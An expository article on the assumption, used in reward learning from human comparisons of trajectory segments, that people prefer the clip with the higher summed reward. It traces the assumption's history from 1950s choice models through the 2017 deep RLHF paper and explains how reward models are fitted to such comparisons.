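# The partial-return assumption in reward learning from trajectory segment comparisons

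## Trajectory segments, rewards and the assumption that people compare sums

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, and someone has to supply the rule that produces it. For many tasks, nobody can write a good rule. A common way around this is preference-based reinforcement learning, which derives a reward rule from hundreds or thousands of comparisons in which people watch two short clips of the agent's behaviour and choose the better one. It is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is also used to train chatbots.

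An answer like "the left one" contains no reward figures, so fitting the rule requires an assumption about how rewards lead to answers. The usual assumption is that people tend to prefer the clip whose steps add up to more reward. This sum is called the clip's partial return because a clip covers only part of a run. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, criticised the assumption and noted that nearly all recent work on learning rewards from such comparisons relied on it. The assumption is still common. *SP3O* (2026), which proposes a different model of people's answers, describes it as the assumption of most existing work, and *PrefO2O* (2026), a method for carrying preferences over from recorded data to live training, uses it without further argument.

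### A corridor with a goal

An agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered by their distance from the goal. The leftmost is cell 4, and the goal, at the right-hand end, is cell 0. The state, meaning the description of the situation at one moment, is the agent's current cell. At each step the agent takes an action, left or right, and receives a reward of −1. A step left from cell 4 leaves it where it is. The episode, one complete run of the task, ends when the agent reaches the goal.

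The reward function assigns a number to each step based on the state, the action and, in some versions, the next state. Here it assigns −1 to every step. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action.

The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment to the end of the episode. An agent that walks straight from cell 3 to the goal takes three steps, for a return of −3. If it first steps back to cell 4, it takes five steps, for a return of −5. Many systems also use a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The first reward counts in full, the next is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, the straight walk from cell 3 has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. From here on, the corridor example uses γ = 1, which means no discounting.

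An optimal policy has an expected return from every state at least as high as that of any other policy. In the corridor, that means always stepping right. The state value is the return expected from a state onward, here under an optimal policy, so the five cells have values −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. The word "expected" matters only in tasks that involve chance, as most real tasks do. The reward is −1 on every step, but value rises by 1 with each step towards the goal and falls by 1 with each step away, so in this task only the values differ between good and bad behaviour.

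The corridor is also a variable-horizon task, which means that episodes from the same state can end after different numbers of steps.

### Why people compare clips

A reward function for a corridor takes one line to write. Harder tasks include cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, two examples from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), where the function would have to turn raw sensor readings into a judgement of progress. Experts struggle even with much simpler tasks. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in a simple gridworld, a small board of cells that the agent moves across. In 53% of cases, the behaviour that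 maximised the expert's reward function departed significantly from what the expert intended.

Their diagnosis was that the experts tended to treat reward as a judgment of how good each action was in its state, whereas the learning algorithm adds rewards up over time. If specialists do not naturally think of reward as something that accumulates, people without their training may not either when they compare two clips. The partial-return assumption requires only that people's answers come out roughly as if they had summed the rewards, even if they never do so consciously.

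Demonstrating a task is hard when the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human's. Having a person score the agent's behaviour throughout training is impractical, because training can take thousands of hours of experience. Comparing segments takes much less human time. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to compare an average pair of segments, and the experiments asked for feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour.

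Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare segments rather than score them, mainly because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also fitted one reward model to comparisons and another to numerical totals, with a program supplying both from the task's true reward. On simulated robots the comparisons worked much better, probably because the scale of rewards varied so much. On Atari video games neither was consistently better. No human did any scoring in that test, so it is evidence about fitting reward models and provides little evidence about what people find easy.

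Papers disagree about whether people find comparisons easier to give than ratings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says pairwise comparisons are generally easier, and adds that an absolute score depends on an unstated baseline. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) says only that comparison is popular because researchers assume it is easier. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite, with people finding ratings less demanding, discouraging and frustrating than comparisons. That paper proposes a rating method, so this result should be treated with some caution. Its other argument does not depend on the experiment. A comparison carries a single bit of information, so a person who sees two terrible clips cannot report that one is better and both are bad.

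Christiano and colleagues found that using single frames on the simulated robots would have required significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame, and raters needed a while to understand very short clips. The researchers settled on clips of one to two seconds. Because these clips contain more than one step, the method needs a theory of how rewards are summed, which single frames would not require.

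### Segments, answers and the formula

A segment is a short sequence of states and actions that a person sees as a clip. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, segments were 25 steps long on Atari and 15 to 60 steps long on the robots. Their segments end with the last action, whereas those of Knox and colleagues also include the state it leads to, so a three-step segment has four states. Neither version includes rewards.

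The person can usually give one of four answers: the left clip, the right clip, "equal", or "cannot tell". The dataset records each comparison as a pair of weights, with all the weight on the chosen segment or, for "equal", half on each. Christiano and colleagues discarded the "cannot tell" answers, as did Knox and colleagues later. This suits the model, which gives every segment a number and so cannot represent two segments that a person cannot rank.

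Now write R(A) for the partial return of segment A, the plain sum of the rewards of its steps. The partial-return model gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

The second form comes from dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{R(A)}$. It is the logistic function of the difference R(A) − R(B), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the difference is zero.

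Suppose segment A has rewards 2, 0 and 1 over three steps, and segment B has rewards 0, 1 and 0. The sums are 3 and 1, so the model's probability that a person prefers A is $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. The probability would be 0.5 if the sums were equal, about 0.73 if A's sum were higher by 1, and about 0.98 if it were higher by 4.

The relationship is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an answer divided by the probability of the opposite answer. For 0.88 against 0.12 the log-odds are 2, which is the difference in partial return. This is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which each item in a paired comparison has a score and the log-odds of winning equal the difference in scores. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict the chance that one beats the other. The partial-return model adds the assumption that a segment's score is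 the sum of its rewards. To learn a reward function, one adjusts the rewards until the predicted probabilities match the recorded answers as closely as possible.

Doubling every reward in the example raises the difference from 2 to 4 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.98, but the optimal policy stays the same. In this model, the scale of the rewards represents how reliably people pick the better segment. As the scale grows, the labels approach noiseless ones, which always favour the segment with the higher total reward.

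### What the formula takes for granted

The formula combines several claims about people, and any one of them could be false while the others are true. Knox and colleagues, for instance, keep the logistic curve but replace the sum with regret, a measure of how far a segment's actions fall short of optimal ones.

The assumption that a clip's desirability is the sum of its per-step rewards is less restrictive than it looks, because the right per-step reward can capture some preferences that seem to be about the whole clip. For example, Christiano and colleagues had contractors judge clips of a robot arm that had to hold its tip near a target. They told the contractors that a clip spent partly near the target and partly far from it was worse than one spent at a middling distance throughout. If the reward is minus the distance, a clip at distance 0 and then 2 ties with a clip at distance 1 for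 both steps, since both sum to −2. If the reward is minus the squared distance, the sums are −4 and −2, so the steady clip is preferred.

Some preferences do not fit a sum of rewards. If a person wants the robot to wave exactly once, no reward for waving can express that unless the state records whether the robot has already waved. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a little memory by letting the Atari reward depend on the last four observations, and suggested that in general it could depend on the whole sequence. The failure over chance outcomes also comes from the sum, because adding up what actually happened gives the buyer of a winning lottery ticket a higher total than someone who sensibly kept the money.

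The model weights every step in a segment equally, which assumes that people do not care when in the clip something happens. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this and thought that explicit discounting would also be reasonable. White and colleagues do discount in their rating model. The original system was inconsistent, because its Atari agent learned with a discount factor of 0.99, so the last step of a 25-step stretch counted for about 0.79 of the first, while its model of the human judge did not discount. When a segment is a single step, even a discounted sum reduces to one reward, so the comparisons carry no information about the discount factor.

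**The model assumes that nothing outside the segment counts.** Contractors were told to "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip" and, on Atari, to disregard how the agent had got into its situation. At least some of the labels therefore came from people who had been told to answer as the model predicts, which leaves open what people do without such instructions. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) drops the assumption and scores a segment by its summed reward plus the value of the state in which it ends. In the corridor, a walk from cell 4 to cell 2 and a walk from cell 2 back to cell 4 both sum to −2. Because the model ignores where each walk starts and ends, it predicts that people choose the two equally often, but most people would presumably choose the walk towards the goal.

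The model assumes that raters' errors follow a logistic curve, so mistakes become extremely rare as the gap between the clips' summed rewards grows. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that any answer from their own raters was random, since people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the question. The model also relies on errors, because noiseless labels would show only which sum is larger, and that can be too little information to recover the optimal policy.

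**The predicted answer depends only on the difference between the sums.** Sums of 3 and 1 give the same probability, 0.88, as sums of 103 and 101, although a person might well find the second pair harder to tell apart. A more serious problem is that adding a constant to every step's reward can change which behavior is optimal without changing any predicted answer for segments of equal length, because both sums rise by the same amount. In the corridor, adding 2 would turn each step's cost of 1 into a gain of 1 and make it optimal never to reach the goal.

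## How summed reward became the default model

In the 1950s, researchers in statistics and psychology used a logistic curve to model how people choose between items. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues combined this curve with the summed reward used in reinforcement learning to evaluate behaviour, and applied the resulting partial-return model to short clips that begin in different states. They cited the older work on choice to support the curve, but gave no evidence that raters judge a clip by its total reward.

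### Choice models from the 1950s

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in a 1952 statistics paper on ranking items by comparing them in pairs. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce set out a more general rule for any number of options. Each option has a positive weight, and the probability of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of the options on offer. If A has weight 4 and B has weight 1, people choose A with probability 4/5. If an option of weight 5 is added, A's probability falls to 4/10 and B's to 1/10, but A is still four times as likely as B. Roger Shepard's 1957 model of how people mistake one stimulus for another has a similar form, so the rule is often named after both Luce and Shepard.

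To get from Luce's rule to the Bradley–Terry model, write each weight as $e^{\text{score}}$ and offer two options. To get from there to the partial-return model, set a clip's score equal to the sum of its rewards. For a three-step clip the weight becomes

$$e^{r_1 + r_2 + r_3} = e^{r_1} \cdot e^{r_2} \cdot e^{r_3}$$

so each step multiplies the clip's weight by a factor of its own. One extra unit of reward multiplies the odds in the clip's favour by about 2.7, whatever happens in the other steps.

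Luce's rule is compatible with many scores other than summed reward. People could judge a clip by its worst moment, or by how promising the situation looks at the end, and their answers could still follow the rule perfectly. Christiano and colleagues describe their formula as the Luce–Shepard rule specialised to trajectory segments. That specialisation introduced the sum, so the older work supports only the curve that relates scores to choice probabilities.

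### Ranking whole demonstrations

In reinforcement learning, one early motive came from swarm robotics. A designer may know what the swarm as a whole should do without knowing what reward each robot should get, and may be unable to demonstrate the behaviour. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) asked the expert only to rank what the robots did. A robot ran a policy for a fixed number of steps, and the expert ranked that run against earlier ones. A program fitted a score to the rankings, and the robot used the score to search for a better policy to show next. They tested the method on a robot finding a location in a maze and on two robots that had to synchronise their movements.

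The score could not rely on any knowledge of the task. A clustering program grouped the robot's raw sensor and motor readings into typical situations, which the researchers called sensori-motor states. They scored each demonstration with a weighted sum of the fractions of time the robot spent in each state, choosing the weights to reproduce the expert's rankings. Suppose a robot spends 70 of its 100 steps moving freely, a state with weight 1, and 30 pressed against a wall, a state with weight −2. Its score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1.

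Giving the robot a reward of 1 for each free step and −2 for each step at the wall, then averaging the rewards, produces the same figure. When all demonstrations have the same length, the average and the sum rank them identically, so the 2011 score ranks them as a summed reward would.

The same researchers spelled out a related connection a year later. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, compared their method with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's own demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning commonly assumes that the reward in a state is a weighted sum of features, such as the agent's speed or whether it has hit a pedestrian. Write Φ(s) for the list of features of state s, w for the list of weights, and ⟨w, Φ(s)⟩ for the weighted sum. The discounted return of a trajectory is then

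$$\sum_{h} \gamma^h \langle w, \Phi(s_h) \rangle = \Big\langle w, \sum_{h} \gamma^h \Phi(s_h) \Big\rangle$$

The left side adds up the rewards step by step, while the right side totals the features over the whole trajectory and then applies the weights once. So any reward function of this type also defines a weighted-sum score for whole trajectories, which is what the program learned from rankings.

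In the 2011 paper, a state's weight reflected how much visiting it helped compared with the policies the expert had seen so far. Unlike the values of a fixed reward function, this weight could be high early in training and fall later, once every robot had learned to visit that state.

*APRIL* also reduced the expert's work. In each round, the program chose a new demonstration based on the expected gain from the expert's answer, and the expert compared it with the best previous one. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn competent policies for two standard test problems, driving an underpowered car out of a valley and scheduling a simulated cancer treatment.

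Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, kept the whole demonstrations and the weighted-sum score, which they applied to the time spent in each state or to discounted totals of features. They described the Luce–Shepard rule as a usual way to model a person's mistakes but chose a model in which the user never errs when the gap between two scores exceeds a threshold δ. Below δ, the chance of a correct answer rises linearly from one half at a gap of zero to certainty at δ. They found δ easier to interpret than the parameters of smoother curves because it has the same units as the score. In experiments where a program emulated the user's feedback, the method needed about two answers to balance a pole on a cart and 15 to keep a simulated bicycle upright.

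Ranking whole demonstrations has the considerable advantage that each one lasts as long as the period over which the policy is judged, so no later consequences are missing from the score. But demonstrations could run to 30,000 steps for the bicycle, and Akrour and colleagues acknowledged that long demonstrations increase the chance of ranking errors. The starting position also affects each demonstration, which the 2011 paper treated as noise and suggested handling by ignoring the first part of each run. In 2014 the group still listed the influence of initial conditions among the problems that future work might reduce.

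### Short clips from the same starting state

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) introduced short clips to preference-based reinforcement learning in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. They argued that a pair of short clips is easier to assess than two whole solutions. Their clips lasted 10 steps, or 300 steps (a few seconds of riding) in a bicycle simulator. Both clips in a pair started in the same state, so the method needed a simulator that could start from any chosen state and a list of sensible starting states, which might exclude, for example, states where the bicycle had already crashed.

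Wilson and colleagues assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip that looks more like what this policy would have done from the same start. They scored each clip by its distance from the target policy's behaviour rather than by reward, adding up the distance over the steps and averaging over the runs that the policy might produce. The difference between the two clips' distances then goes through an S-shaped curve based on the normal distribution, which is very close to the logistic.

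In the corridor from the previous section, suppose that the target policy always steps right and that two clips start at cell 2 and last two steps. The first clip goes right twice, as the target policy would, through cells 2, 1 and 0. The second goes left and then right, through cells 2, 3 and 2. If distance counts only position, the second clip is 0, 2 and 2 cells away from the target path, a total of 4. The model of Wilson and colleagues therefore predicts a strong preference for the first clip. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that each is equally likely to be preferred.

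Both models add something up over the steps, but Wilson and colleagues add up departures from good behaviour. In that respect their score is closer to the regret model that Knox and colleagues proposed ten years later than to the sum of rewards. One weakness is that someone must define a sensible distance between two states, which is hard for a robot with dozens of joints or for a video game screen. Their experiments also provide no evidence about human judgement, because the expert was a program that knew the target policy and compared clips exactly as the model assumed.

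Another approach from the same period kept the common starting state but used no score. From one state, the program tries each of several actions, follows its current policy afterwards, and asks the expert to compare the resulting runs. It then learns which action to prefer in each state. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour and colleagues explain the motive with a medical example: conventional methods need a number for a patient's death, but any such number is fairly arbitrary, and only trial and error can show how it affects the treatment policy.

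In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) reported that many methods split a trajectory's score into a sum of scores for its individual steps. They avoided calling these scores rewards, partly because the expert's standards may change during training. They also pointed out a problem with comparing runs that start in different states. If a person prefers a robot that started next to the door to one that started across the room, the reason could be the starting position or the robot's behaviour. They knew of no algorithm that could handle such preferences. In December 2017, the month the survey appeared, Christiano and colleagues presented a method that compared runs starting in different states.

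### The 2017 paper

Christiano and colleagues followed the basic approach of Akrour's group and took their style of question from Wilson and colleagues. They replaced the weighted sum of features with neural networks so the method could work on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and on raw images from Atari games. They also compared short clips instead of whole trajectories, which gave them about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work for less than ten times as much human time.

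The clips no longer shared a starting state, because the researchers cut them from the agent's recent runs. They did not assume that they could reset the system to any state, and in a complex environment the agent usually could never reach a randomly chosen state. They wrote that having different starting states "complicates the interpretation of human comparisons" but that their algorithm overcame the difficulty even when raters did not understand it.

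That claim rests on the overall success of the trained agents. The paper reports six variations on the method, such as choosing clip pairs at random and shrinking clips to one step, but none in which both clips start from the same state. Raters were also told to disregard how the agent had got into its situation, and that they could treat clips beginning after the agent had died as "purely average play". These instructions make it hard to tell how much of the difficulty of differing starts the algorithm overcame by itself.

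The paper states the summing assumption in two forms. The first is a definition. Preferences are *generated by* a reward function r if a person prefers one segment to another whenever its rewards under r have the larger sum:

$$\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \sum_t r(o^1_t, a^1_t) > \sum_t r(o^2_t, a^2_t)$$

Here σ¹ and σ² are the segments, and o and a are the observation and action at each step. The definition describes noiseless labels, and the researchers used it to decide what counts as success. If a known reward function generates the preferences, an agent trained on them should collect a lot of that reward, which anyone can check.

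The other form is the summed-exponential formula from the previous section, which the researchers used for fitting. It allows for mistakes. If one segment totals 3 and the other 2.9, the definition requires the person to always choose the first, while the formula gives that choice a probability of only 0.52. Both forms use the same undiscounted sum, which the paper introduces as an assumption in each case.

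Training ran as a loop of three processes. The agent practised and tried to maximise the predicted reward. The system sent pairs of clips from this practice to a person to compare. A program refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far, with several refinements to make the fit more stable. When the researchers instead collected all comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task, because the agent's behaviour later changed. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to endless rallies.

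The tests covered eight simulated robotics tasks, including running, swimming and balancing a pendulum, and seven Atari games. The agent never saw the true reward. With 700 comparisons, it nearly matched an agent trained directly on the true reward in all eight robotics tasks. Human answers were half to fully as efficient as answers computed from the true reward, depending on the task. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human answers did better than computed ones, apparently because the raters had instructions to favour clips in which it stood upright.

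Atari was harder, but with 5,500 human comparisons the agents learned substantially on most games. They usually did about as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of computed answers. On Qbert, the agent trained on human answers failed to clear the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human answers played better than a standard learning algorithm trained on the real score. An agent exploring at random seldom overtakes another car, but raters tended to reward any progress towards it.

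Besides the backflip, the researchers used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars. No existing reward function described these behaviours. The labour was also cheap. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

These results established that the method works, but they are weaker evidence for the summing assumption. Each result with human raters comes from a single training run, whereas the other curves average three or five runs. One of the researchers compared the clips for two of the eight robotics tasks, and the researchers also did the comparisons for the new behaviours. Many of the tasks also do little to test the assumption. If a robot's task is to run to the right, moving right is good wherever the robot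 is, so the clip with more rightward movement is better under almost any theory of how people judge.

The Enduro result fits the assumption poorly. The game gives no points until a car has passed another, so raters who favour a car that is closing in are responding to what is about to happen. One of the three conference reviewers, who recommended acceptance, thought that people's preferences probably follow value, or something like it, rather than reward alone. If so, the learned reward would include some expected future reward, which could explain why it sometimes trained agents better than the true reward did. The reviewer also asked whether the compared clips started in different states.

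The suspicion cannot account for every such case. Agents also sometimes beat those trained on the true reward when their training answers were computed from sums of the true reward, with no human judgement of value. Another reviewer found this result highly unexpected and was not satisfied with the explanation that the learned reward was smoother. Two of the three reviewers complained that the method added little to earlier preference-based learning. None objected to the sum itself, although one had identified the problem later critics would raise with it.

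### From robots to chatbots

Robotics researchers arrived at a similar formula independently of the Atari work. Also in 2017, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues learned people's driving preferences by showing them pairs of simulated car trajectories. They scored each trajectory by summing weighted features along it, and modeled the probability that a person chose one trajectory over the other as the logistic function of the difference in scores. Both trajectories in a pair started from the same state, a safeguard that Christiano and colleagues had given up.

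In deep reinforcement learning, the 2017 formula spread together with its short clips. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues combined it with human demonstrations on nine Atari games and did better than pure imitation on seven of them. In 2021, Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel published PEBBLE, which let the agent explore without any reward before the first comparison and recalculated the rewards of the agent's stored experience each time the reward model changed. Both systems made better use of scarce human answers, but they still scored a clip by its summed reward.

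The summed-reward formula was still the default in 2026. Anyone who compares a new method with older ones has a practical reason to keep it, whether or not they think it describes people well.

Developers of chatbots use the same curve to compare whole responses. A rater sees two responses to one prompt, and the reward model usually gives each complete response a single score. In reinforcement learning terms, the response is one step, so the sum has only one term and the partial-return assumption has no effect, which leaves only the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses also start from the same prompt, as the clips of Wilson and colleagues started from the same state, and the rater sees each response to its end. The success of chatbots trained this way is therefore at most evidence about the curve, and provides almost no evidence on whether people who watch two seconds of a moving robot add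 up rewards.

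## How a reward model is fitted to comparisons of segments

A reward model is usually a neural network that takes in one step of behaviour and outputs one number. Its training data contain only judgements of whole clips, not of single steps. The fitting procedure connects the model's outputs to these judgements with a sum, a logistic curve and a standard classification loss.

### The training loop

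The system that Christiano and colleagues built, like many later ones, repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, the system cuts the resulting runs, or rollouts, into segments of equal length, and a person compares them in pairs.
2. The reward model scores every step of both segments, and the system adds up the scores within each segment.
3. The logistic function turns the difference between the two sums into a predicted probability that the person prefers the first segment.
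4. The system adjusts the network's weights to bring its predictions closer to the answers.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, using the model's per-step outputs as rewards.

The sum appears only in steps 2 and 3. The agent learns from the separate outputs, so a model that predicts every answer correctly can still mislead the agent if it divides the sums wrongly among the time steps.

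The rewards also change while the agent is learning from them. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and handle such changes fairly well. On Atari, they trained the reward model on the initial comparisons before the agent started learning, to reduce the risk that the agent would learn lasting bad habits from an untrained model.

The researchers collected labels more often early in training. On the robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from clips of an untrained policy. After that, the labelling rate fell in proportion to 2,000,000/(T + 2,000,000), where T is the number of time steps so far, so it had halved by step 2,000,000. The early labels provide a usable reward quickly, and the later ones cover situations that only a more skilled agent reaches. Human raters followed this schedule only roughly, and the researchers blamed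 one contractor's departure from it for uneven progress on Hopper, the one-legged robot.

### What one answer changes

Let Δ be the partial return of segment A minus that of segment B, as the model currently scores them, and let P be the probability that it gives to A. The cross-entropy loss for one comparison is

$$\text{loss} = -\big[\mu \log P + (1-\mu)\log(1-P)\big], \qquad P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

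where μ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B and ½ if they answered "equal". If the model gave A a probability of 0.88 and the person chose A, the loss is 0.13. If they chose B, it is 2.13. Fitting means finding weights that make the total loss over all comparisons as small as possible.

Suppose the person chose A, so the loss is −log P. The slope of the logistic function is P(1 − P), which gives

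$$\frac{d\,\text{loss}}{d\Delta} = -\frac{1}{P}\cdot P(1-P) = -(1-P)$$

Raising the reward of any step in A raises Δ by the same amount, and raising the reward of any step in B lowers Δ by the same amount. To reduce the loss, training therefore pushes up the reward of every step in A and pushes down the reward of every step in B, all with the same strength, 1 − P. The person may have decided because of a single moment, but that moment gets the same push as every other step in the clip.

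The push is larger when the model assigned the answer a lower probability. An answer assigned probability 0.88 produces a push of 0.12 per step, and the opposite answer would have produced a push of 0.88 in the other direction. For an "equal" answer, the push on each step of A is ½ − P, which moves the two sums closer together.

In practice, a single network computes the rewards for all steps, so adjusting the reward for one step also changes the rewards for similar steps, including those in segments that nobody has labelled. A few hundred labelled comparisons can therefore produce rewards for millions of steps.

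### Finding the step that mattered

Suppose a robot has four kinds of step (*roll*, *grasp*, *turn* and *wait*) and the person cares only about grasping a cup. In clip A, the robot rolls up to the cup, grasps it and turns away. In clip B, it waits for three steps. The person prefers A.

All four rewards start at zero, so P is 0.5 and the push is 0.5. If each update moves the rewards by 0.2 times the push, the rewards for *roll*, *grasp* and *turn* each rise to 0.1. *Wait* occurs three times in the losing clip, so its reward falls to −0.3. The sums are now 0.3 for A and −0.9 for the losing clip, and the model gives the person's answer a probability of 0.77, up from 0.5. The three steps in A still have equal rewards, so the rewards don't show which of those steps the person liked.

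A robot trained on these rewards could roll back and forth indefinitely and never touch the cup, since rolling earns as much as grasping. Further comparisons can correct this:

- **Roll, wait, turn against wait, wait, wait.** The person sees no grasp in either clip and answers "equal". The model currently gives the first clip a probability of 0.69, so training lowers *roll* and *turn* and raises *wait*. The fit is exact when *roll* and *turn* add up to twice *wait*.
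- **Roll, wait, wait against turn, wait, wait.** The person again answers "equal". The two *wait* steps occur in both clips and cancel out, so the fit is exact when *roll* equals *turn*.

Together, the two answers imply that *roll*, *turn* and *wait* have equal rewards. The first comparison then reduces to *grasp* against *wait*, and only a higher reward for *grasp* can explain it. The method works because a kind of step has the same reward in every clip, so clips that combine it with different steps provide separate equations.

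The example also shows why answers of "equal" are useful. In Atari games with rare rewards, two clips often both scored zero, so the program that stood in for a person reported a tie. Christiano and colleagues noted that these ties gave the reward model significant information, as long as they were not too common.

The three answers do not determine how much higher the reward for *grasp* should be. The push (1 − P) shrinks as the reward grows but never reaches zero, so when the answers are perfectly consistent, the best fit is an infinitely large reward. If one rater in twenty preferred the waiting robot, the reward would settle about 2.9 above the others, because the log-odds of 0.95 are 2.9.

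### How credit spreads when labels are few

Real tasks have far more than four kinds of step, and a few hundred labels may not be enough to distinguish the steps that matter from those that happen to occur with them. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that many reward functions give the preferred clips higher totals, and that the choice among them becomes arbitrary when there are too few labels.

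Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that a standard model trained on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, learned per-step rewards that were almost constant within a segment. In a task where the arm pulls out a peg, more than 40% of steps had a true reward below 0.05, but most of the model's rewards were around 0.4 to 0.5.

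Gao and colleagues' explanation is that the loss stops separating two segments once the preferred one has the higher sum. That is too strong, since the gradient pushing the sums apart is still about 0.5 when they are nearly equal and 0.12 when they differ by 2. A simpler explanation may be that small differences add up. In a 25-step segment, a gap of 0.16 per step makes the sums differ by 4, which gives the preferred segment a predicted probability of 0.98. A nearly flat reward can therefore fit the labels very well, leaving little gradient to sharpen it.

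Longer segments should make the problem worse, because each answer then covers more steps. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) collects preferences over whole trajectories and acknowledges that this can make it harder to tell which steps led to the preference than with shorter segments.

Spreading credit can also help the agent, which may be why agents trained on computed labels sometimes beat those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward is positive for any behaviour that is typically followed by high reward. In the cup example, a reward for rolling up to the cup would guide a robot that has not yet managed to grasp anything. But turning away afterwards earns the same credit without giving the robot any useful guidance, so the benefit depends on what else is in the clips.

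Verma and Metcalf's method, one of two that try to direct credit to particular steps, keeps the plain sum of step rewards and adds a second loss. They train another network to predict what happens next in a clip, and treat the steps it relies on most as the most important. The second loss pulls each step's reward towards a share of the clip's predicted total that matches the step's importance. On average, their agents collected 20% more reward on Meta-World and 15% more on a set of simulated control tasks than agents trained with earlier methods.

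Gao and colleagues replace the plain sum with a weighted one. Steps that resemble a step in an expert's demonstration get larger weights, and the weights within each segment add up to 1. The push on a step is its weight times (1 − P). If *roll*, *grasp* and *turn* had weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, *grasp* would get eight times the push of *roll* or *turn*.

With 200 labels and one demonstration, this raised the success rate from 23.2% to 74.8% on a sweeping task and from 2.0% to 41.2% on closing a box. It made little difference on turning a dial, at 48.4% against 44.0%. The demonstration may account for part of the gain on sweeping, since a method that learned from it alone reached 54.4%. On closing a box, methods that used only the demonstration reached at most 17.6%. A loss like Verma and Metcalf's, used with the researchers' own weights, gave a success rate of 36.8% on sweeping.

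In a test with 200 human labels on each of two tasks, the weighted method also beat the two alternatives tested. The method assumes that the decisive moments resemble what an expert would do. If a person rejects a clip because the robot drops the cup, the drop resembles nothing in the demonstration and gets a small weight.

### What the 2017 system added

The basic procedure is unreliable with little data. Christiano and colleagues trained their reward model for the robots on 700 comparisons, but the model had more than 4,000 weights between its two hidden layers of 64 units alone. They made several additions to the procedure that had helped in early experiments.

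The reward model averaged the outputs of three networks. Each network learned from its own sample of the comparisons, drawn at random with replacement, so some comparisons appeared several times in a sample and others not at all. Averaging partly cancels errors that differ between the networks.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" holds out 1/e of the data, about 37%, for each network to check its predictions on comparisons it has not learned from. It also penalises large weights, which discourages a network from memorising individual answers, and adjusts the penalty to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio suggests memorising, and a lower one suggests that the penalty is too strong for the network to learn much. The penalty also stops rewards from growing without limit when the answers are perfectly consistent.

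The fit can allow for a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. A random answer is A half the time, so the predicted probability of choosing A changes from P to 0.9P + 0.05, which stays between 0.05 and 0.95. Suppose the model scores A 10 points above B, but the rater chooses B by mistake. Under the plain formula, the loss is about 10 and the gradient for each step's reward has a magnitude of almost 1, the maximum. Under the adjusted formula, the loss is about 3 and the magnitude is less than 0.001, so the mistake has almost no effect on the model. The disadvantage is that correct answers also have almost no effect when the model is confident and wrong.

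**Choosing queries by disagreement.** The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, used all three networks to predict the rater's answer for each, and showed the rater the pairs whose predictions varied most. Predictions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 suggest that the labels collected so far are not enough to determine how the two clips compare. If all three predictions are 0.5, the networks consistently rate the clips as about equally good, so there is less reason to show the pair to the rater.

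Comparisons of equally long segments cannot determine the average level of the rewards, so the system shifted the outputs to a mean of zero. It also rescaled them to a fixed standard deviation, 1 on the robots and 0.05 on Atari. Rescaling lets the reinforcement learning algorithm run with its usual settings, but it discards the original scale, which reflected how consistently people answered. Shifting the mean does no harm when all episodes have the same length, but it can change the task when the agent can affect when an episode ends.

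### Removing the parts one at a time

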